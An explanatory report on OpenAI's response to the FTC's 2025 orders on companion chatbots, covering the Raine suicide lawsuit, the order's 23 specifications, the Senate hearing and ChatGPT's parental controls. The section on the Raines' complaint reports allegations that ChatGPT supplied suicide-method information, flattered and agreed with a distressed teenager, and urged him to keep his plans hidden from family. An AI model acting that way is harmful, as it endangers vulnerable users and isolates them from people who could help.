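# OpenAI's Response to the FTC's 2025 Orders on Companion Chatbots

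## The Raine lawsuit and the FTC's study

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, announced that it had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responded with a short public statement promising to engage with the agency. The statement matters mainly because of its timing. Two weeks earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT had sued the company over his death. The FTC's order was also legally binding, and a public statement could not satisfy it.

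The order required a special report, which is a sworn written answer filed with the agency along with documents. OpenAI had begun announcing new safeguards for teenagers before the order arrived, and it continued to do so in these weeks. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a post from early September, it promised parental controls within a month. Only the sworn report, not the statement or the safeguards, answered the FTC's order.

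The FTC's study is about companion chatbots, which simulate human-like communication and can act as a friend or confidant. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, but the Raines argue through much of their lawsuit that it became a companion to their teenage son.

### Adam Raine and his parents' complaint

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their son Adam, of Orange County, California, had died by suicide on 11 April, aged 16. He played basketball, read avidly and was considering a medical career, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the legal teams representing his parents.

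Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the Raines' suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI, but another chatbot company, Character.AI, had faced a similar one since the previous autumn. The judge in that case let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The case will probably not produce a verdict that the Raines can cite, because both defendants agreed to settle, according to the headline of JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

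*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) sets out Matthew and Maria Raine's account, which no jury has yet heard. Their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. His parents allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources and then continuing the conversation, and that its replies drew him away from his family. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, they say, ChatGPT urged him to keep the matter hidden. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

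The Raines blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model Adam used: a memory feature, on by default, that stored personal details; human-like expressions of empathy; a tendency to flatter and agree (sycophancy); and replies that invited the user to keep talking. They argue that OpenAI had the means to step in, since ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but no conversation was cut off and nobody told his parents.

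However, the Raines also allege in the complaint that the last image Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk. Flagged messages that led to no action suggest that OpenAI had warnings and did not use them, while a zero score suggests that its detector did not work. Both could be true, and either might support a claim of defective design, but a jury would have to consider them separately because they are different failures.

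The allegations about testing connect best with what OpenAI has published. According to the Raines, Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also cite GPT-4o's scores in the documentation for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in tests with a single question and answer, but its score was 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions, which is reasonable but still an inference.

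The Raines make seven legal claims based on these facts. Two rest on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took care. The first is defective design, for which California has two tests. A product fails if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, and the Raines say GPT-4o fails both. The second is that OpenAI failed to warn of dangers it knew of or could have known of. Two negligence claims also concern design and warnings, but depend on whether OpenAI acted with reasonable care. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law includes the argument that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence. The remaining two are wrongful death, for the parents' own loss, and a survival action, for the claims Adam could have brought had he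 lived. The Raines later filed the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which again begins with the product liability and negligence claims.

Besides damages, the parents asked for an injunction requiring age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, notice to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, warnings about dependency, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI soon announced parental controls and alerts about teenagers in distress. These measures overlap with some of the parents' requests, but because they are voluntary, they come without an independent monitor.

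### OpenAI's replies

On the day of the filing, a spokesperson offered the family sympathy and said the company was reviewing the complaint. OpenAI also published a long post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises but did not name Adam Raine. Much of the post describes safeguards already in place. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It also said that automatic filters blocked replies that went against this training, with stronger protection for minors, and that in the US ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line.

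OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the company wrote, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period offer an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that its filters had let some content through because they rated it as less serious than it was.

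OpenAI does not concede in either passage that these failures happened to Adam Raine. But the passages describe in general terms two failures that his parents allege in his case, and they make it harder to argue that such failures were unforeseeable. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness in long conversations "over time", without saying when. If the case reaches trial, that date could matter a lot, because the warning and negligence claims depend on what the company knew while Adam was still using the product.

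In the same post, OpenAI said that human reviewers could refer a case to the police if a user seemed to be planning to harm other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. It promised parental controls for teenagers "soon" and said it was exploring a way for them to name a trusted emergency contact.

The company's formal defence, filed on 25 November 2025, was much harder in tone. OpenAI told the court that the full chat history showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The filing said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. TechSpot quoted OpenAI's argument that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused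 or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of service, which forbid seeking advice on suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". Claims Journal reported his view that OpenAI was faulting Adam for engaging with ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

The two sides disagree less about the transcripts than this exchange suggests. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources. Their case is about what the chatbot did afterwards, so a count of 100 referrals does not defeat it. Adam's earlier history is a more serious difficulty for them, because they have to show that the design was a substantial factor in his death. The design need not have been the only such factor, but OpenAI will presumably argue that the other causes were enough by themselves.

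The misuse argument looks weaker because it depends on Adam's use having been unforeseeable, and the Raines quote Altman saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". A term of service that forbids asking about suicide is also some evidence that the company expected people to ask.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it filed, OpenAI explained how it was handling the case. It promised to start with the facts and to argue with respect for the people involved. It said the complaint had used selective portions of the chats, so its response had to include "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. OpenAI had given the transcripts to the court under seal. In a 17 December update, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision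 on what to make public.

### From one case to several dozen

In November 2025, seven other sets of plaintiffs petitioned to have their suits handled together with the Raine case, arguing that all eight concerned the same product and would face the same defences. Five of the eight were wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to the plaintiffs' summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Two of those who died were minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey.

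Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. Other plaintiffs had joined by then, and the order covers 12 cases. (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. Murphy left out one additional suit because he had no confirmation of proper notice.) OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it, but Murphy did not record their reasons. He paused every case, including the Raines' suit, which was the oldest, until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file discovery motions or press challenges to the pleadings.

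OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, said that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases and asked people to "reserve judgment" while the facts came out in court. New cases followed, and at a hearing on 24 July lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. In early August Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee, and warned that he would restructure it if its members failed to cooperate (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

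The families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026. There appears to have been no ruling on the merits of the Raines' claims by then, and no trial date. In a separate federal suit over a murder-suicide, OpenAI asked the court to pause or dismiss the case because a similar one was pending in state court. Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve the matter, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling means that OpenAI must defend itself in state and federal court at the same time, but it does not decide whether the company is at fault. Public authorities have since gone to court as well, including eight state attorneys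 general who filed suits in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### The FTC's study and the commissioners' reasons

The FTC issued its orders sixteen days after the Raines sued. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Companies must comply with a 6(b) order, but receiving one does not mean they are suspected of breaking the law. The seven recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram and its parent, Meta Platforms, OpenAI OpCo, Snap and X.AI. OpenAI OpCo, the subsidiary that develops and sells ChatGPT, is also a defendant in the Raine case. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to young users, limit it and tell parents about it, and how they make money from engagement.

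The commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the study was meant to protect children online and ensure that the United States "maintains its role as a global leader" in AI. Neither he nor the agency mentioned the Raine case in the announcement.

*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with Adam Raine's death and the record he left of his conversations with ChatGPT, then quotes messages from the chatbot, citing the parents' complaint. Meador qualifies this account with "allegedly". He is less cautious in claiming that "Adam's case is not an outlier", for which he relies on press reports about other chatbots. JURIST cites a later OpenAI disclosure, from October 2025, that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. That figure counts users and does not show how many of their conversations went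 badly.

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted the same way for different reasons. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) begins with the Trump administration's policy of American dominance in AI and the FTC's commitment to letting the technology reach its potential. She was concerned about reports of "alarming interactions" between chatbots and young users, and about suggestions that employees had warned their companies about weak protection. The articles she cited dealt with sexual conversations, and her statement does not mention suicide or Adam Raine. Both commissioners cited America's AI Action Plan. Holyoak cited its call to innovate faster and remove regulation, while Meador cited its acknowledgment that the inner workings of advanced AI systems are "poorly understood", which he treated as a reason to investigate.

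Holyoak's statement also shows that the idea for the study did not originate with the Raines' lawsuit. She had already been publicly urging a 6(b) study of children and companion chatbots, and she cited speeches she gave in April and June 2025, months before the Raines sued. The lawsuit seems to have given the existing proposal a concrete example and moved ChatGPT near the centre of a discussion that had until then been mostly about Character.AI and Meta.

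Meador went further than his colleagues on what might follow the study. He wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" and that those who offer them must comply with consumer protection law. The Raines' strict liability claims also assume that ChatGPT is a product, although Meador was writing about federal law and his view does not bind a California court. He acknowledged that the study had no enforcement purpose, but wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations showed that a company had broken the law.

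## What the order required OpenAI to disclose

The FTC sent all seven companies the same questions. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is a template with a blank for the company's name, 23 numbered requests (called specifications) and five pages of definitions and instructions. It shows what the agency first asked for. Companies could then negotiate changes with FTC staff, but any that OpenAI agreed to are not public.

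### Why ChatGPT counts as a companion

The specifications concern any "AI Companion Product or Service". The FTC defines this as a computer program, available through a website, app or device, that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication" with a user. Its examples of such communication are emotional support, entertainment, and social, educational or professional advice or services.

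ChatGPT meets this definition through homework help alone. The definition depends on what a program can do, so it covers ChatGPT even though OpenAI offers it as a general assistant and many people never confide in it. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process*, the formal decision behind the study, describes companions more narrowly, as technology that simulates both communication and "interpersonal relationships". If the order had used that wording, OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT fell outside it or that only some conversations counted.

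Because the definition is so wide, OpenAI's usage figures would cover people debugging code as well as teenagers looking for a friend, so long sessions would not by themselves show that anyone was using ChatGPT as a companion. Some of the questions suit Character.AI better, since its users talk to invented personas. The FTC marked several of these "if applicable", including a request for the 100 most popular characters in each age group.

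The order divides users in the United States into children (under 13), teens (13 to 17), young adults (18 to 24) and people aged 25 or over. It also uses "minors" for everyone under 18. Companies had to report on any other age bands below 25 that they used. The boundary at 13 matches federal law, which requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting data about younger children. The FTC (2025) listed compliance with its rule on children's online privacy among the subjects of the study.

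These breakdowns require a company to know how old its users are. A company that could not answer a question in full had to give the information it had and explain what was missing and why. Such an explanation from OpenAI would itself be informative, because protections for teenagers depend on identifying them.

### Deadlines and negotiation

The order came by courier with a cover letter dated 10 September 2025 from April Tabor (2025), the FTC's secretary. Tabor asked each company or its lawyers to hold a phone call with staff by 25 September about the timing and format of the submission.

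Within 14 days of service, a company also had to tell FTC staff whether it had all the information it needed to respond. If it did not, it had to list, orally and in writing, each question it could not fully answer and the names and addresses of whoever held the missing information. OpenAI OpCo, the subsidiary that received the order, did not have to collect material from separately incorporated affiliates, but it had to hand over any of their material it already possessed or controlled.

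The special report was due 45 days after the FTC served the order. Unlike OpenAI's blog posts, it had to be sworn to by an official who had prepared it or supervised its preparation. The FTC warned that failing to file or filing a false report could bring penalties under federal law.

The FTC encouraged companies to propose narrower questions where a smaller search would still meet its needs, and OpenAI had good reason to try. In Specification 15, for example, the FTC asked for the date of every user message that broke a company's rules, the user's age group and what the company did about it. If seeking advice on suicide breaks OpenAI's terms of service, as the company argues in the Raine case, every such message from an American user would belong in the report. So many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT that the list would be very long even if only a small fraction of them broke the rule.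 OpenAI probably ended up answering a much narrower version.

### The 23 specifications

Most of the questions cover the period from 1 January 2022 until the company has fully complied, which includes all the time ChatGPT has been publicly available. The FTC set no date range for its questions about company rules, age restrictions and most kinds of research.

| Subject | Specifications | What the FTC asked for |
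|---|---|---|
| The company | 1–6, 23 | Ownership, finances, numbers of staff working on safety and on engagement, and documents used to prepare the answers |
| Revenue and engagement | 7, 8 | Monthly revenue and usage by age group; plans to make people chat more often or for longer |
| Claims made to users and parents | 9 | Advertisements, warnings and help pages, with their timing and prominence |
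| Testing before and after release | 10–14 | Decisions about sexual content; training, safety tests and release standards; later monitoring and mitigation measures |
| Rules and age restrictions | 15, 16 | Enforcement of company rules; methods of establishing users' ages |
| Complaints | 17 | Monthly counts, the complaints themselves and concerns from staff |
| Internal research | 18–21 | Studies of harm and engagement; settings and their take-up; usage patterns among minors |
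| Personal data | 22 | What the company collects, infers, stores, shares and deletes |

Several of these questions bear on what the Raines allege. The FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of time spent on the product, by age group and month. The 95th percentile, which only the heaviest 5% of users exceed, can reveal heavy use that an average would hide. With OpenAI's figures for teens, FTC staff could see how unusual Adam Raine's alleged 3.7 hours a day was. The agency also asked for any connection the company had drawn between revenue and engagement, and for investor presentations that showed plans to keep users in conversation longer.

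Specification 12 covers the testing of each product's first release and every later version with materially different or improved abilities. A company had to state which harms it had looked for, which thresholds it had applied, which protections it had rejected and why, and the job title of whoever approved the release. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, falls within the period. The FTC did not ask directly how long pre-release testing took, but a full set of documents would probably show whether OpenAI did compress months of evaluation into a week.

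The questions about personal data also cover summaries and inferences that a company generates from conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature, which the Raines criticise, looks like an obvious example. OpenAI would have to explain what it uses this data for, how long it keeps it, who can see it, and whether a parent can ask for it to be deleted.

### Parental controls and age prediction

The order defines a mitigation measure as any rule, protocol, strategy or action designed to make a harmful effect rarer or less severe. Its examples include parental controls, time limits, default settings and automatic referrals to suicide prevention services. OpenAI launched its parental controls, which let a parent manage a teenager's linked account, on 29 September 2025, after the order was issued but before the reporting period ended. Four of the order's specifications cover these controls.

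In specification 9, the FTC asked what OpenAI had told people about parental controls, and how prominently. The company had to provide each materially different advertisement, notice and help article, any information it gave app stores about the controls, and a representative sample of the chatbot's own replies. The specification presumably covers OpenAI's early September post promising the controls, since the order required the company to account for such public statements.

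Specification 14 covers measures that a company considered or tested after release. OpenAI had to provide any test results, state which measures it had adopted or removed, and explain why it had rejected others. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT almost three years after releasing it. If the company discussed them earlier and decided against them, its answer should explain why. That explanation could matter more than a description of the finished controls, because it would show what the company knew about the risks to teenagers and what it weighed against them.

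Under specification 17, the FTC asked for complaints about parental controls, with identifying details removed. It also asked for "all Documents" about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised, including the company's analysis and any response. This demand is stricter than most of the others, which let a company choose documents "sufficient to show" its answer. The order defines documents to include drafts, Slack messages and work-related material on employees' own phones. The answer would show whether OpenAI staff had given the kind of warning that worried Commissioner Holyoak.

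In specification 20, the FTC asked whether each setting that users can change was on by default, whether people had to opt in or opt out, whether it differed by age, and how many people in each age group had opted in. The last figure is especially useful for ChatGPT's parental controls, because a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. Dividing the number of linked teenagers by the monthly number of teenage users, which specification 8 covers, would give a rough take-up rate. A low rate would mean that the controls protect few teenagers, however well they work.

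Take-up is weak evidence of effectiveness, however. The FTC asked companies for existing tests and research but did not order new ones. If OpenAI had never measured whether its parental controls reduce harm, it could truthfully answer that it had no results.

Specification 16 covers age prediction, OpenAI's system for estimating from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18. The FTC asked about every method of checking or estimating age that a company used or had "considered", so the request also covers systems still under development. It also asked for the related research and the reasons for rejecting any alternatives. OpenAI had to explain what happens when someone's messages suggest that they are a minor, and which protections then apply.

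The same specification covers all testing, audits and analysis of these methods. For age prediction, the important results would be how often the system mistakes teenagers for adults, which denies them the protections meant for minors, and how often it mistakes adults for teenagers, which restricts them unnecessarily. The FTC asked only for the company's findings and did not set an acceptable rate for either error.

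### Confidentiality and enforcement

The FTC may report confidential commercial or financial information from the companies' answers only in aggregate or anonymous form. If a company marks its submission "confidential", the agency must give it ten days' notice before disclosing any of it, unless an exception in the FTC Act applies. The FTC could therefore publish how many of the companies turn on parental controls by default, without giving OpenAI's opt-in figures. Even anonymous findings may have to be vague, because only seven companies received orders, two of them Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, and readers could easily guess which company a distinctive figure came from.

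These limits apply to the agency. Nothing in them stops OpenAI from publishing its own answers.

They also do not keep the answers from the FTC's investigators. The agency can use what it learns from a 6(b) study to open an investigation or help an existing one, according to *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Insurance Journal. Holyoak wrote that such studies help the FTC approach its "policy and enforcement work in an informed manner". The resolution behind the study also authorises every kind of compulsory demand available to the agency, so staff are not limited to the original order.

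The FTC was already investigating OpenAI. In July 2023 it had sent the company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information about possible violations of the law. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the agency was examining whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices, or in deceptive practices "relating to risks of harm to consumers", including reputational harm. Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, described the issues as the scraping of public data and the publication of false information. Bloomberg reported that the investigation was still under way in September 2025.

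The questions in the FTC's 2023 demand overlap with those in the 2025 order, although the 2023 demand was not about children. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* noted that the 2023 demand covered OpenAI's advertising, its public statements about what its products could do, and its disclosures about their limits and risks. Specification 9 of the 2025 order covers many of the same topics. The 2025 order allowed companies to refer to answers they had already given the FTC in other matters, so OpenAI may have answered part of it by citing its 2023 file.

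The special report could help investigators because it puts a company's public claims beside its internal test results. If OpenAI told parents that a protection worked while its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC would have the beginnings of a deception case. It is not publicly known whether the answers have helped in this way, either in the 2023 investigation or in the separate 2026 one that CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* covers.

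### Whether OpenAI has filed

There appears to be no public confirmation that OpenAI filed its special report, or of when it did. Companies send these reports to the FTC privately, so the lack of confirmation does not suggest that OpenAI failed to comply.

The original deadline almost certainly slipped. The date of service is not public, but if the order reached OpenAI on 11 September, the 45 days ended on 26 October. By then the FTC had been closed since midnight on 1 October, when government funding lapsed (FTC, 2025). Funding returned on 12 November, according to Judge Jeremy Kernodle's (2025) *Order Granting Motion to Lift Stay* in an unrelated case against the agency.

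The closure's effect on the deadline is less clear. In *Shutdown of Federal Trade Commission Operations* (2025), a plan from late September, the FTC said it did not expect to pursue its ongoing studies while closed. It extended the response dates for civil investigative demands and subpoenas by the number of days it was shut, unless the commissioners ordered otherwise. The plan does not mention 6(b) orders. If the FTC treated them the same way, OpenAI's deadline would have moved to about 8 December.

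The lawyer Stacey Brandenburg wrote in ZwillGen's *Six Weeks In, U.S. Government Shutdown Delays Inject uncertainty Into FTC Probes* (2025) that companies could not submit responses to investigative demands or negotiate their scope during the shutdown, and that deadlines might be suspended "explicitly or implicitly". Wilson Sonsini's *What's Happening at the FTC During the Government Shutdown* (2025) predicted that staff would be eager to make up time in paused investigations and might set tight deadlines after the shutdown. OpenAI could also have agreed a different date with staff before the shutdown, so 8 December is only an estimate.

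The study seems to have been unfinished well into 2026. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, warned investors about the inquiry in its stock market filing that May, according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). In August, the FTC's web page for the study, *6(b) Orders to File Special Report*, still showed no findings. The agency can take years to publish a report on a 6(b) study.

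## What OpenAI said and the safeguards it promised

### The statement of 11 September

An OpenAI spokesperson gave reporters the company's response on 11 September 2025, the day the FTC announced its orders. The fullest version, two sentences long, appears in CBS News' *FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbot companions and their effects on children*. OpenAI said it was prioritising "making ChatGPT helpful and safe for everyone" and that safety "matters above all else when young people are involved". It recognised that the FTC had "open questions and concerns" and said it was committed to "engaging constructively and responding to them directly".

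SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) quoted nearly identical wording from a statement to CNBC, while Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* quoted only the second sentence. OpenAI evidently gave the same prepared statement to several outlets.

The claim about priorities is hard to test because OpenAI gave no measure, date or figure. OpenAI acknowledged that the agency had concerns but did not say whether it thought them justified, and it did not mention the Raine lawsuit or any harm to a user. The promise to respond adds little, because the order already required a sworn answer. The word "constructively" might mean that OpenAI did not plan to fight the order, but the company did not promise to make its answers public.

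The published text of OpenAI's reply mentions no safeguards, though a spokesperson may have mentioned parental controls in a part that no outlet quoted. Reporters seem to have added the references to these controls, which readers could easily mistake for part of the reply. Axios wrote in its own words that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced such features, and only then quoted the spokesperson. CBS News took its description of the controls from a company blog post. Nearly the same passage appears in an Associated Press story by Ortutay (2025), *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, when OpenAI had not yet answered her request for comment.

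Character.AI told the Associated Press that it looked forward to "collaborating with the FTC on this inquiry", and cited a separate experience for under-18s, a feature called Parental Insights, and notices in every chat that a character is not a real person. Snap described its My AI chatbot as "transparent and clear about its capabilities and limitations" and said it hoped to work with the agency on policy that "bolsters U.S. innovation while protecting our community". Meta declined to comment on the inquiry, but a spokesperson told CBS News that it was working to make its chatbots safe and age-appropriate for children. Alphabet and xAI did not immediately respond.

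Of the companies quoted, only OpenAI mentioned that the FTC had concerns. It had fewer safeguards to list that day than Character.AI because most of the new protections it had announced for teenagers were not yet available.

| Safeguard | Announced | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take a break in long sessions | Before 2 September 2025 | Live on 11 September |
| Distressed conversations sent to a reasoning model | 2 September 2025 | By about 29 September 2025 |
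| Parental controls, with alerts to parents | Details on 2 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Quiet hours | 16 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Age prediction | 16 September 2025 | From 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow |

### The 120-day plan

In its post of 2 September, OpenAI previewed its work for the next 120 days, to 31 December. It promised to launch as many improvements as possible in that time, which is a weak commitment. OpenAI gave a firmer date for parental controls, "within the next month".

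The plan also relied on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to get around them. It had recently introduced a router, software that picks a model to suit the conversation. Under the plan, the router would start sending conversations in which OpenAI's system detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, even if the user had chosen a different model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* reported that this routing was active for all users by the time the parental controls launched.

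Someone using GPT-4o, as Adam Raine did, could therefore get a different model partway through a conversation. That might help with the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted in August. But the switch works only if the system detects the distress, and the Raines allege that OpenAI's software failed to detect the danger in the last image their son uploaded.

OpenAI said it would take advice from an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it had begun to convene earlier in the year, and from a network of more than 250 physicians. Over 90 of the physicians had already contributed to research on how OpenAI's models should behave in mental health contexts. The council advises on products, research and policy, but OpenAI makes the decisions.

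### The Senate hearing of 16 September

Five days after the FTC's announcement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Matthew Raine testified, as did two mothers who had sued Character.AI. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI had published two posts about teenagers.

Sam Altman signed one of them, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), in which he wrote that the company's principles were in conflict. He thought conversations with AI deserved the kind of legal protection given to talks with a doctor or lawyer, and that adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they liked within broad limits. For teenagers, he ranked safety above both privacy and freedom. An adult could get help writing a story that depicts a suicide, but ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with a teenager even in creative writing.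 If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, then the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

The 11 September statement had put young people's safety "above all else", and Altman's post specified what it would take priority over. The post also changed OpenAI's position on referring self-harm cases to the police. Three weeks earlier, the company had said it was not doing so.

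It is less clear how firm the change was. Altman wrote that the company "will contact the authorities", but OpenAI's other post that day, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), said only that the company "may involve law enforcement". At the end of the month, OpenAI was still working out when and how to involve them.

The timing drew criticism. Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, remarked that Altman's post had "just coincidentally" appeared that morning. According to O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach,’ parents testify*, Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called a big announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing "a fairly common tactic". The suspicion is reasonable, but we can't judge from the timing whether the safeguards would work.

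Matthew Raine said that OpenAI's request for 120 days "to think about it" was not enough. He wanted the company to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o immediately. In *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and added that he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old as ChatGPT had talked to his son. He argued that ChatGPT should not discuss suicide or self-harm with minors at all, and that OpenAI could prevent it because ChatGPT already shut down conversations on some political topics.

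One of the mothers, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had got past the parental controls and screen time limits her family used. Her case shows why some parents wanted changes to the chatbots themselves, though it concerned Character.AI and is not evidence about OpenAI's controls.

After the hearing, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters cited the company's plans for age prediction and parental controls in an email to NPR, whose story The Public's Radio carried. The hearing also led Hawley to write to Altman on 18 September asking for documents on the risks to children and teenagers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). This congressional request was separate from the FTC's order.

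### How parental controls work

OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September, within the month it had promised. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to connect accounts. Both need their own ChatGPT accounts, and the link takes effect only when the person invited accepts. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent.

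When a parent and teenager link their accounts, ChatGPT automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay on the teenager's account. Only the parent can turn these limits off.

The parent can also change other settings from a control page. At launch these let a parent:

- set quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT;
- turn off voice mode;
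- turn off memory, so that ChatGPT neither saves personal details nor uses them in replies;
- remove the ability to create or edit images;
- keep the teenager's conversations out of model training.

OpenAI had twice said that parents would also be able to disable chat history, but the launch list does not include that option. Neither does the company's help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026.

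The defaults matter because many parents will probably never change them. According to the help page, image generation, voice mode and the use of conversations for training all stay on until a parent turns them off. So does memory, except in some regions. Quiet hours stay off until a parent schedules them. A parent who only links the accounts therefore gets the content limits but usually leaves memory on, which the Raines list among GPT-4o's design faults.

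Alerts to parents are also on by default, though parents can opt out. An automated system looks for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The alert describes the type of concern but does not include the conversation, and parents cannot read a teenager's chats at other times either. OpenAI warns that the system does not monitor conversations in real time and may miss some concerns.

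OpenAI later widened these alerts. In a July 2026 update to the launch post, the company said it would tell parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The update appears in the Swedish version of the post, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). By November, reviewers could also send alerts about behaviour that suggested disordered eating. The help page does not describe OpenAI itself calling the police or emergency services.

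The biggest weakness is probably that a parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, told the senators that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. A parent who doesn't know won't send an invitation, and a teenager who is hiding something has good reason to refuse one. A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent of the change but stops sending the alerts.

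OpenAI raised the idea of a trusted contact for teenagers in August, but the feature it eventually released is for adults only. There is therefore apparently nobody OpenAI would alert about a teenager who has no linked parent.

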